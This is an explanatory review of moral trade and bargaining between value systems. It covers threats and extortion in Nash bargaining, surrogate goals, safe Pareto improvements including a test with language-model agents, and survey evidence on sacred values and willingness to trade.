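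For example, the Bliss group has 24 per cent of the votes, so with fully movable votes it would need at least four issues to have a chance of winning one on its own. The Wisdom group, with 16 per cent, would need six. Together they have 40 per cent and would need only two, if they could agree on which one to contest. But either group would be better off with a secure right to use its own units than with any of these chances, as long as the Local group didn't mind how those units were used.

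## Guarding against threats

Even if the Bliss group has a secure right to its units, another group could fill other units with suffering, or offer not to in exchange for payment. A *threat* is a commitment to make things worse by someone else's values unless they concede something. A good threat can get the threatener a better deal even if nothing else changes about what the two sides own or want, and people sometimes carry out their threats.

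### Threats, trades and refusals to deal

In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit to mistreating many animals unless he gives her resources, which she would use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better if she had never existed.

Paul's offer to Victoria wasn't a threat. He would have gone on eating meat if she had turned him down, which she considered bad, but he wasn't eating it to influence her. A useful test is whether someone would still do the harmful thing if it had no effect on the other side's choices. If Paul had started eating steak twice a day to get a bigger donation from Victoria, the extra steaks would have been a threat.

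This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have done. Christopher planned to give $1,000 to the gun control campaign. If he had told Rebecca he planned to give $3,000, she could not have known whether he really did or was trying to get better terms. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann also finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. Most defences against threats depend on someone being able to tell them apart.

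### How a threat changes the bargain

Nash's original rule took the default as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended it to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. These commitments determine the default, and the parties bargain from it.

Suppose Alice and Bob have linear views and hold 50 units each. Alice can commit to an act that would cost her 1 unit and do Bob as much harm as losing 20. The default moves from (50, 50) to (49, 30). By agreeing, they can keep all 100 units instead of ending up with the equivalent of 79, so they have a surplus of 21 to divide. With equal weights, Nash's rule gives each of them half of it:

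Alice: 49 + 10.5 = 59.5

Bob: 30 + 10.5 = 40.5

Alice has gained 9.5 units without carrying out the threat. In general, if a threat would hurt her by *c* units and Bob by *h* units, she gains (*h* − *c*)/2, so she can benefit from any threat that would hurt him more than her.

If Bob can make the same threat against Alice, the results are as follows:

| | Bob makes no threat | Bob threatens |
|---|---|---|
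| Alice makes no threat | Alice 50, Bob 50 | Alice 40.5, Bob 59.5 |
| Alice threatens | Alice 59.5, Bob 40.5 | Alice 50, Bob 50 |

Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, each gets 50 units, the same as if neither had. But the default is now 29 each, so they would lose 42 units between them if negotiations broke down, whereas without the threats they would have lost nothing.

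Threats favour whichever side can hurt the other at little loss to itself, which isn't always the side with more resources. After the Local group's trade, Bliss holds 59.4 units and Wisdom holds 39.6. If Wisdom could use 1 unit to create misery that Bliss minded as much as losing 20, Nash's rule with equal weights would give Bliss 49.9 and Wisdom 49.1. People who care a lot about preventing bad things are easy to hurt in this way.

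### Why people carry out threats

In Nash's model, the parties know each other's options and preferences, so they always reach an agreement. Real threateners often have to guess these. Suppose Alice's threatened act is equally likely to be as bad for Bob as losing 20 units or losing 5, and only he knows which. She can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If she demands slightly less than 5 units, he will always comply. If she demands slightly less than 20, he will comply half the time, and the other half she will carry out the threat and lose 1 unit. The larger demand gains her about 9.5 units on average, so she should choose it even though she will have to carry out the threat half the time.

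The target may also have to guess whether the threatener is bluffing. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers threateners who know better than their targets how much they would lose by carrying out a threat, for example through damage to their reputation. Bob might refuse because he wrongly thinks Alice is bluffing.

Threats can also collide. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people who send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting:

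| Time | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can read each other's programs, but the two people choose the programs at the same time. Each person might expect the other to send a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives in to any program that never gives in. The best reply to that is a program that never gives in. If both people reason this way, one assistant will insist on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, and the meeting won't happen.

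In a *commitment race*, each side has a reason to commit before checking what the other has done, because whoever commits first leaves the other to choose between giving in and disaster. If each side locks in a demand for 60 of the same 100 units, no agreement is possible.

Finally, the target may have a policy of never giving in. If the threatener doesn't know about the policy, or committed before learning about it, the threat goes ahead.

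### The trucking game

A well-known experiment published by Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss in 1960 suggests that merely being able to make threats can lead people to do worse. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) explains that participants ran two rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and tried to make as much money as possible by delivering goods quickly. Each earned 60 cents per trip, minus a cent for every second it took. The short route included a one-lane stretch that the trucks had to cross in opposite directions, and the long route always lost money. The obvious solution was to take turns on the short route.

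Some participants also controlled a gate that could block the other truck on the short route. Without gates, the average pair made a total of $2.03 over 20 trips. When only Acme had a gate, the average pair lost $4.06, and when both had one, they lost $8.75. Even Acme, which made $1.22 on average when there were no gates, lost $1.19 when it had the only one. *The Face of Bargaining* also reports that two-sided threats made agreement hardest and that one-sided threats caused somewhat less difficulty.

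This is the opposite of what Nash's model predicts for a one-sided threat. But the money was imaginary, so participants were free to care more about beating each other than about their earnings. Philip Gallo found in 1966 that people did much better in a version of the game with real money. A gate is also a weapon, not just a way to threaten, and the original participants couldn't talk, so they couldn't say what they wanted in return for opening it. The experiment is better evidence that people misuse weapons in a silent contest than that they can't handle explicit threats. It is also weak evidence about how people act when their moral convictions are at stake, since they might then be more careful or more stubborn.

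### How a few executed threats could outweigh everything else

On some views, threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future even if they are rarely carried out. Suppose 1 per cent of resources go to carrying out threats and 99 per cent go to good things. If a unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1.

If bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the total reaches zero when executed threats take up a share of 1/(1 + *w*):

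| How much more bads weigh than goods | Share of resources at which total value is zero |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Forethought gives several reasons why bads might weigh more than goods. Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Others think there is a limit to how good things can get but not to how bad. It might also take fewer resources to produce very bad things than equally good ones. This reason seems especially relevant to threats, because a threatener will look for the act that does the most harm with the fewest resources.

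#### Which views are most at risk

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how different views fare if executed threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources. Some of their conclusions depend on how a view with an upper limit on value combines goods and bads. Such a view might weigh them *jointly*, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the limit to the result, or *separately*, by applying diminishing returns to each before subtracting.

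For example, suppose that *x* units of something good have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches but never reaches 1, and that people have 10,000 units and spend 1 per cent of them on executed threats. If we weigh goods and bads jointly, 9,900 units of good minus 100 units of bad leaves 9,800, which is worth 99.99 per cent of the maximum. If we weigh them separately, using the same formula for each, the goods are worth 0.9999 and the bads −0.9901, so the total is about 1 per cent of the maximum.

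| Type of view | Do bads weigh much more than goods? | Would trade lead to a mostly great future despite some executed threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads weighed jointly | No | Likely |
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads weighed jointly | Yes | Unlikely |
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads weighed separately | Either | Unlikely, with a total value of zero at best |
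| No upper limit | No | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others |
| No upper limit | Yes | Unlikely |

In the third row, the future would probably be worse than nothing if the disvalue of bads had no limit, or a much larger limit than the value of goods. If nobody carried out any threats, the future would probably be mostly great on every view except the linear ones.

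These verdicts assume that carrying out the threats would be bad on the view in question. An executed threat against Bob harms animals, which matters to him and to anyone else who cares about animals, but not to Alice. An executed threat is therefore bad on a given view only if it harms something that people with that view value. Still, many people object to suffering, which makes it an obvious thing to threaten.

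Nobody has a good estimate of how many threats people would carry out. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. It still thinks preventing executed threats is worth a lot of effort, even if this requires sacrifices. It also warns that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

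### Refusing to concede

The simplest defence is never to give in. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him, because she would gain nothing and could lose a unit.

But refusing to give in can leave Bob worse off if it doesn't deter enough threats. Suppose that Alice would threaten Bob every time if he were known to give in, and that he would lose 9.5 units each time. If he always refuses, he loses 20 units whenever she carries out the threat. Refusing is better for him only if it prevents more than 52.5 per cent of the threats. He should also consider that some of the harm may fall on animals or people who had no say in his policy.

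Baumann worries that a policy of refusing to give in to threats could provoke punishment. Threateners gain less when people adopt such policies, so they might hurt those who do, to discourage others. To be effective, the punishment would have to target what the person cared about. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks strong commitments not to give in might still be valuable. The objection also seems weaker when there are many potential threateners, because each would have to use its own resources on a punishment that mostly benefited the others.

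### Leaving threats out of the default

A mediator could achieve something similar by choosing a bargaining rule that ignores threats. The mediator would base the default on what Alice would do if she could not influence Bob, rather than on what she has committed to do. The default would still be (50, 50), and her threat would gain her nothing. The ROSE value, proposed on the online forum LessWrong, is one attempt at a threat-resistant rule.

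A mediator should not ignore every kind of pressure, though. Economists also call it a "threat" when some parties could leave and make their own deal, which is an ordinary refusal to deal with the others. Suppose three parties can share 90 units if they all agree and get nothing if talks collapse, but two of them could leave and divide 70 units between them as they liked. Splitting the 90 units equally would give those two only 60 between them, so they would leave.

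| How the rule treats the option to leave | Each of the two | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30 | 30 |
| Counts 35 each as their default | 41.7 | 6.7 |
| Requires only that they do no worse than by leaving | 35 | 20 |

Ray and Vohra (2024) show that some standard conditions and a new one lead to the approach in the last row. This approach treats each party's option to leave as a constraint on the agreement and does not subtract its value from what that party gets. Each party gets enough to make it stay, but no extra share of the surplus for being able to leave.

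A threat-resistant rule still requires the mediator to know what each party would have done anyway, and everyone has a reason to lie about that. The rule also works only if the threatener accepts it. If Alice has already committed to hurting Bob unless he pays, a mediator who awards him 50 units is in effect telling him to refuse, and Alice will then hurt him.

### Banning threats

Most legal systems already forbid blackmail and extortion, so a settlement between value systems might do the same. Forethought is unsure whether a ban that reliably prevented such threats would be acceptable to everyone or would last.

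Suppose that 10 per cent of negotiations with threats break down and the threats go ahead. If only Alice can make a threat, she expects 58.45 units and Bob expects 39.45. A ban on threats would give them 50 each. Bob would welcome the ban, but Alice would refuse it unless he compensated her with at least 8.45 units, and the ban would then itself be a way to extort him.

If both sides can make threats, each expects only 47.9 units, so both would gain from a ban. If only one side will be able to threaten the other but neither knows which, each expects 48.95 units without a ban, so both would still gain from agreeing to one. As with two great powers sharing the pie, the best time to agree is while either side could still become the victim.

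People could also get round a ban by changing their values. If Alice came to enjoy mistreating animals for its own sake, she could truthfully say that she would do it anyway, and that Bob was only paying her to stop. A law could avoid this problem by banning the harmful act itself, which would protect Bob whatever Alice's motives were. But the parties would have to agree on which acts to ban, and some might want to do things that others can't stand.

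### Surrogate goals

People who can't prevent threats might still be able to make them less harmful. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone adopts so that threats will target it instead of what they really care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann published the first article on it a year later.

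In Baumann's example, Alice wants to live, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. So she makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob now threatens to make such a sphere instead. She might still pay him, but if she doesn't and he carries out the threat, the only result is an extra platinum sphere.

People can't easily change their goals like this. Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work similarly, by drawing attacks away from the country or religion itself, though he finds this debatable. He thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

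A surrogate goal does not reduce extortion. Suppose the target of a threat pays 9.5 units nine times out of ten and suffers harm worth 20 the other time, for an average loss of 10.55 units. With a perfect surrogate goal, the average loss is still 8.55, because the payments continue. The benefit matters much more on views that give executed threats a very large weight, or when the harm would fall on others.

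#### Making the surrogate attractive enough

The surrogate goal must not distract Alice from her other goals, which is why Baumann chose something that rarely occurs naturally. Alternatively, she could care about spheres only when someone made them to threaten her. She also needs a goal that Bob can't attack at the same time as her original one. If her surrogate goal were preventing murder, a death threat would target both. Baumann suggests caring more about larger spheres, so that Bob could escalate by threatening to make a bigger one instead of adding a death threat.

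Bob must also believe that she has changed. But after the change she has a reason to hide it, since anyone who knows she hates platinum spheres can threaten her with them. Baumann suggests that she should announce the change before making it, and that advanced AI systems might be able to verify each other's goals.

The hardest condition to meet is that Bob should find threatening the surrogate about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is less attractive, he may stick to the original threat or punish Alice for changing. If it is more attractive, she will face more extortion. The right balance depends on Bob's costs, which Alice may not know, an obstacle that *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also describes. For example, if some threateners can get platinum cheaply and others can't, no single sphere will be equally attractive to all of them.

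Surrogate goals get more complicated when many people adopt them. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may still prefer to threaten Alice's life because that affects them all at once. But if people with different original goals share a surrogate, each may have to respond to threats that would otherwise have targeted someone else.

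Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, objected that surrogate goals are unstable. He argued that once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping her new values, although he isn't sure how.

#### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like a normal one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. A third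 version of each scenario has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared several methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one. Another was *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the desired responses. They also tried a three-step method, in which a model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding normal threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

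Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat match most closely, and the three-step method was a close second. Simple instructions did much worse. But fine-tuning had larger side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the models could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuning changed their behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1–5 points for the three-step method. The three-step method also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of ability.

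These results show that a surrogate goal can be fairly precise without changing much else. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were far behind the best available by 2026, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better. More seriously, the experiment tested only the targets of threats. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make, so we don't know whether threats would have shifted to the surrogate goal. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the matching response to a surrogate threat is less clear when the target can fight back, for instance by countering rumours with a positive publicity campaign.

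### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been under the original rules, however that conflict would have gone. An ordinary Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, so the parties need to agree on what that default is.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want to annex a desert with large oil reserves. If both insist, they will go to war, and they may never agree on who would back down. But DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two parties who would otherwise fight over territory could avoid the destruction of war by holding a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the land equals its chance of winning the war.

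#### Fighting on paper

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to do this without estimating anyone's chances. In their example, two players each choose whether to dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. The second player can also concede completely, for payoffs of 8 to the first player and 0 to herself, but she never would because swerving is always better for her.

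The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. If only the first player wrote "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first pays her 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a five in twelve chance of the real disaster, and otherwise they both swerve.

| Choices | Original result | Result after choosing on paper |
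|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every result is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces. In both versions, a player should dare only if the other has less than a one in six chance of daring. Each player now loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash, but swerving also gives a better result, and the two changes exactly balance, so the threshold stays the same. If both are too confident, they will still clash, but they will lose much less.

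An outsider can sometimes help when there is no wasted option like conceding. Suppose the players have only the four original results. They could agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the real disaster but pay an investor 24, which still leaves them with −9 each. This outcome is as bad for them as the disaster, but the investor receives what the disaster would have destroyed. If each player dares one time in six, the investor's claim is worth two thirds of a unit on average. The players can sell the claim in advance and share the proceeds.

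All this assumes that the players will treat the paper game exactly as they would have treated the real one, and that payments can make up for the losses. The second assumption may fail if someone thinks no amount of money can compensate for the harm.

#### Would people agree to a safer conflict?

A party might worry that agreeing to a compromise would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate when their first choices would lead to a bad result. In the scheduling example, each assistant could insist on its owner's favourite slot but switch to slot 3 if the other assistant is willing to do the same. Both owners would then get 1 instead of 0.

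They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party should be willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get from any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each person. Renegotiating this far doesn't weaken either person's bargaining position, because neither could get less than 1 in a Pareto-optimal deal. The result can't guarantee more than that, so the parties may still miss out on slots 1 and 2.

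One key assumption is that nobody punishes a program just for being willing to renegotiate. This seems plausible for people whom renegotiation doesn't affect, but someone who profits from looking dangerous might punish that willingness. The programs must also read each other perfectly, which people and governments can't do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach based on promises that others can verify afterwards, including promises to give up certain actions.

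#### How often they are available

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games and checked how many had a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, which gives the players' representatives different goals, worked in about 6 per cent. Choosing on paper worked in 9 per cent, and in 46 per cent if the players could also pay each other.

That is a large increase, but in 71 per cent of the games where the last method worked, it could benefit only one player. The other would be no worse off, but would have no reason to agree and might demand something in return. In another 8 per cent of all games, both could gain but preferred different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which to choose. Random games may also be a poor guide to real conflicts, in which people usually share some interests and clash over others.

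Even when both sides accept a safe Pareto improvement, whoever had the stronger threat before usually still gets the better deal. Someone who also wants to stop giving in to threats would have to combine the improvement with a policy of refusing them. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that anyone who wants to punish the refusal will target the platinum sphere.

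## Whether people will accept a trade over moral convictions

People may refuse a deal even if it is better by both sides' values, divides the gains fairly and involves no threats. Some think it is wrong to bargain over moral convictions at all. Others are offended by the other side's offer, or never notice that they would benefit.

### What moral theories say about trading

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have the least reason to object to moral trade, and Ord expects them to see a lot of value in it. Most of them don't mind who brings about a good result, so a consequentialist vegetarian would value a meatless meal equally whether she or a friend ate it.

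A deontologist who thinks it would be wrong for her to eat meat may find it much less important to stop other people from eating it. Ord replies that if she avoids meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably cares at least a little whether they suffer, so she should see some value in other people giving up meat.

Some deontologists also think that an act's moral worth depends on its motive. If Victoria gives to poor people only because of her deal with Paul, these deontologists may see little merit in her gift. But Ord points out that Paul's persuading her may still have merit, and that it would be strange for a moral theory to imply that a world where poor people get help is in no way better than one where they don't. He adds that societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder.

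Virtue ethicists judge an act by whether a person of good character would do it, and getting someone else to act compassionately isn't obviously compassionate. Ord replies with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. After a year without meat, Paul might come to care about animals. Or he might learn only that his diet is worth several hundred dollars to Victoria, and go back to eating meat when the deal ends. Ord gives no evidence about which is more likely, so this part of his defence is rather speculative.

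### Complicity and paying people to stop

Ord suggests that strict moral rules could even encourage trade. Someone might think she must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade someone else to do so. This is the weakest part of his defence, because many people who think lying is wrong also think it is wrong to get others to lie for them.

The same worry arises when people help with each other's projects. Ruth could work on Sam's project with a clear conscience if she thought it was just less useful than her own, but not if she thought it was wrong. Rebecca and Christopher's deal is easier to defend because both stop funding opposing causes and give to a charity they both like. Even so, an opponent of abortion might feel that by redirecting her $1,000 she had sold the lives it could have saved, even though she expects no increase in deaths overall because the other side also withdraws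 its money.

Ord's comparison with prison is also imperfect, because prison punishes people for doing wrong, while a trade rewards them for stopping. We don't usually pay people not to commit murder. Someone who thinks eating meat is nearly as bad as murder may feel that Paul has no right to charge for giving it up. She could still pay him without thinking the price was fair, as people sometimes do with ransoms.

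Rewarding people for giving up a practice also gives others a reason to start it. Ord acknowledges that someone who thinks animals don't matter might take up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless, and accepts that it could remove much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people who strongly believed their offers were doing harm would stop making them. This assumes they can see the harm, but Victoria would know only that Paul had given up meat, not that two strangers had started eating it after hearing about her offer.

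### Outsiders and the correct moral view

Suppose Christopher's gun control campaign is twice as effective as Rebecca's campaign against it. Without a deal, their two gifts would have had the same net effect as a $500 gift to his campaign. The deal removes that benefit. Christopher may think $2,000 for Oxfam more than makes up for this, but an outsider who supports gun control and cares nothing for Oxfam is worse off.

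Ord hoped that the benefits of widespread trade would outweigh the harms to people outside each trade, but in Riker and Brams's example, trading votes left all three voters worse off. The balance depends on how much each trade affects outsiders. Private deals about diets and donations probably affect them less than vote trades do, because votes help decide what everyone must live with.

If there are objective moral truths, a trade could make the world worse by the correct standard, even if nobody holds that standard. Ord thinks this is unlikely because people's views probably cluster around the truth. If their views pointed systematically away from it, moral education and strength of will would make things worse too, and trade would be a minor part of the problem.

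A pure trade really does improve the world if at least one party who judges it an improvement has the correct moral view and the right facts. The danger comes from mistakes that both parties share. For example, two slaveholders with different religious beliefs could have made a deal about funding churches that seemed good to both of them but relied on their slaves' labour. It therefore makes sense to show a proposed deal to people who disagree with both sides.

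### How many people say they would trade

Pelc contrasts consumption tastes, such as a liking for blueberries, with moral tastes, which people want others to share. In theory, trade could satisfy moral tastes too. He imagines a vegetarian who doesn't care what software she uses and a campaigner for open-source software who doesn't care what he eats. For a year, she uses only open-source software and he gives up meat. If everyone had a different pet issue and was indifferent to all the others, perfect trade would satisfy them as fully as if they all agreed on one issue. Political polarisation makes such trades harder, because people who once had no opinion about someone else's pet issue now take their party's side on it.

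Pelc ran two surveys in 2024 to test whether people would accept such deals. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 to give to their political party or to their side of the abortion debate, and that someone else had $100 for the other side. In the scenario, a friend suggested that they both give the money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. When the deal concerned parties, 86 per cent of people found it acceptable, compared with 73 per cent when it concerned abortion.

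The second survey took place in the last days before the presidential election and included 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing by sending the money to public parks, but 83 per cent still accepted it.

He also asked people in the first survey for their main reason to hesitate:

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
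| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. That is clearly true for party donations, but for abortion the two moral objections together were more common than distrust.

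As Pelc expected, strong partisans were less willing to trade than moderates (78 per cent agreed, compared with 88 per cent). The opponent's level of commitment made almost no difference, although he had expected people to be keener to trade with a strongly committed opponent because they would be more pleased to stop that person's donation. He suggests that dislike of committed opponents may have cancelled out the extra moral gain.

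His own model suggests a simpler explanation. A Democrat's utility in the model is

*γ*(*D* − *R*) + *α*(200 − *D* − *R*),

where *D* and *R* are the donations to the Democratic and Republican parties, *γ* is how much she cares about the contest between them, and *α* is how much she values the parks. If both people give $100 to their parties, her utility is 0. If both give to the parks, it is 200*α*. Her gain depends neither on her own partisanship nor on her opponent's. But if he breaks the deal and she keeps it, she gets 100*α* − 100*γ*, so a strong partisan has more to lose from cheating. This fits with distrust being the most common concern.

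Before answering, half the people in the first survey read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to agree, perhaps because they disapprove of vote trading. The effect was stronger among people who reasoned in terms of duties and disappeared among those who leaned towards consequentialism.

The evidence that moral outlook predicts willingness to trade is weaker than the draft's introduction implies. In the first survey, consequentialists were only slightly more willing to trade, and the difference was weakly significant by the usual standards. In the second, they were no more willing. The introduction also describes conservatives as less willing, but the first survey found no link with political ideology. Atheists were more willing in the second survey, and believers were less willing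 the more religion mattered to them.

The second survey also tested whether an imaginary successful trade would make people more tolerant of the other party. The draft reports no statistically significant effect. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, which appears to be a later version, Pelc is more hopeful that trading may foster political tolerance.

These surveys suggest that people may be willing to redirect donations as part of a trade, but nobody had to give up real money. The deals were also unusually easy to accept, since they sent money to popular causes and didn't require anyone to do something they thought was wrong.

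### When a better offer makes people angrier

A *sacred value* is something people treat as too important to exchange for ordinary goods such as money. Offering such an exchange is a *taboo trade-off*. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are offended even to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country is worth. In two experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that putting a price on sacred values provoked outrage and "moral cleansing", in which people reaffirm the values under attack.

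Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied the same reaction in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each person responded to hypothetical peace deals that required a painful compromise. A third of them saw only the compromise, a third saw it with an added material benefit, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Here is one set of deals for each group:

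| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
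| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

Everyone in the study opposed the compromises, but only some were *absolutists*, who ruled out a compromise however much their people would benefit. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees.

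Material benefits made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal, but had the opposite effect on non-absolutists. Absolutists reacted the same way when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, so the offence wasn't only about cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would feel intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support violence fell by three quarters. Ginges and colleagues designed these concessions to have no material value. For example, the settlers' original deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians giving up their claim to return would have had no practical effect.

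The researchers measured anger and support for violence, but not whether people would sign a deal, so symbolic concessions may have made people hate the compromise less without making them willing to accept it. They also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make a significant result easier to get. Atran says in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) that his team has found that material incentives can backfire in several countries, including Indonesia, India, Afghanistan and Iran. This makes the effect look less specific to one conflict, but it is not an independent replication.

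Northwestern University's *Financial interests trump democracy* (2026), by contrast, describes an experiment in which Americans' financial interests often outweighed their commitment to democratic norms. This doesn't contradict the Israeli and Palestinian results, since people can support a principle without treating it as sacred. Ginges and colleagues classed people as absolutists if they would refuse a compromise however great the benefit. A mediator should find out whether the parties are absolutists in this sense before offering them money.

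#### Deals that both publics prefer

A newer survey, reported in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025), found more room for agreement between Israelis and Palestinians. In spring 2022, the researchers asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals. For each of eight issues, including settlements, holy sites, prisoners and water, a deal either kept or changed the current arrangement, which allowed 256 combinations. Each person ranked eight deals and then placed the status quo among them. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each public valued each change.

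They estimated that both publics preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical changes that could improve daily life. This is good evidence for negotiating over many issues at once, since someone looking only at the most contested issues could easily miss such deals.

But the method assumes that people will accept a loss on one issue for a large enough gain on another, which absolutists refuse to do. It also estimates average preferences, so a deal that does well overall could still enrage a large minority. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Cavatorta and colleagues found that exposure to violence made compromise harder for Israelis, so support may well have fallen since.

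### Negotiating over values and interests

People who are willing to negotiate can still miss a good deal. Thompson and Hrebec's *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (1996) reviews 32 experiments on agreements that were worse for both sides than another available option. People reach such agreements partly because they misread each other. Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* reports that most negotiators start out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. But people sometimes settle for less even when they know their interests are compatible.

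Thinking of a dispute as one about values seems to make a mutually beneficial agreement harder to reach. In an experiment in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (Harinck and De Dreu, 2004), people negotiated over either interests or values, under high or low time pressure. Those who negotiated over interests got better joint results, especially when they had more time. With less time pressure, negotiators were more likely to get stuck early. Getting stuck led those negotiating over interests to start looking for solutions that suited both sides, but it had no such effect on those negotiating over values. Extra time alone may therefore do little to help people resolve a moral dispute.

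*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) cites several other studies that also found worse results when people saw a dispute as one about values. Harinck was an author of at least half of them, so independent replications would be useful. In one study, people didn't take up good trade-offs even when they knew the other side's priorities, which suggests that more information isn't always enough.

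Attempts to remove the disadvantage of negotiating over values have had mixed results. Encouraging a sense of shared identity didn't help, and neither did getting people to consider the costs of negotiating. But in one experiment, thinking positively about the other party beforehand removed the disadvantage.

In an online experiment, Schuster and colleagues had 253 people negotiate with a simulated partner to test an exercise that encouraged people to be collaborative, curious and creative. The exercise led people negotiating over practical benefits to propose more mutually beneficial trade-offs, but had no such effect on those negotiating over values. It did make people negotiating over values happier with the outcome and more respectful of their partner, which could help an agreement last.

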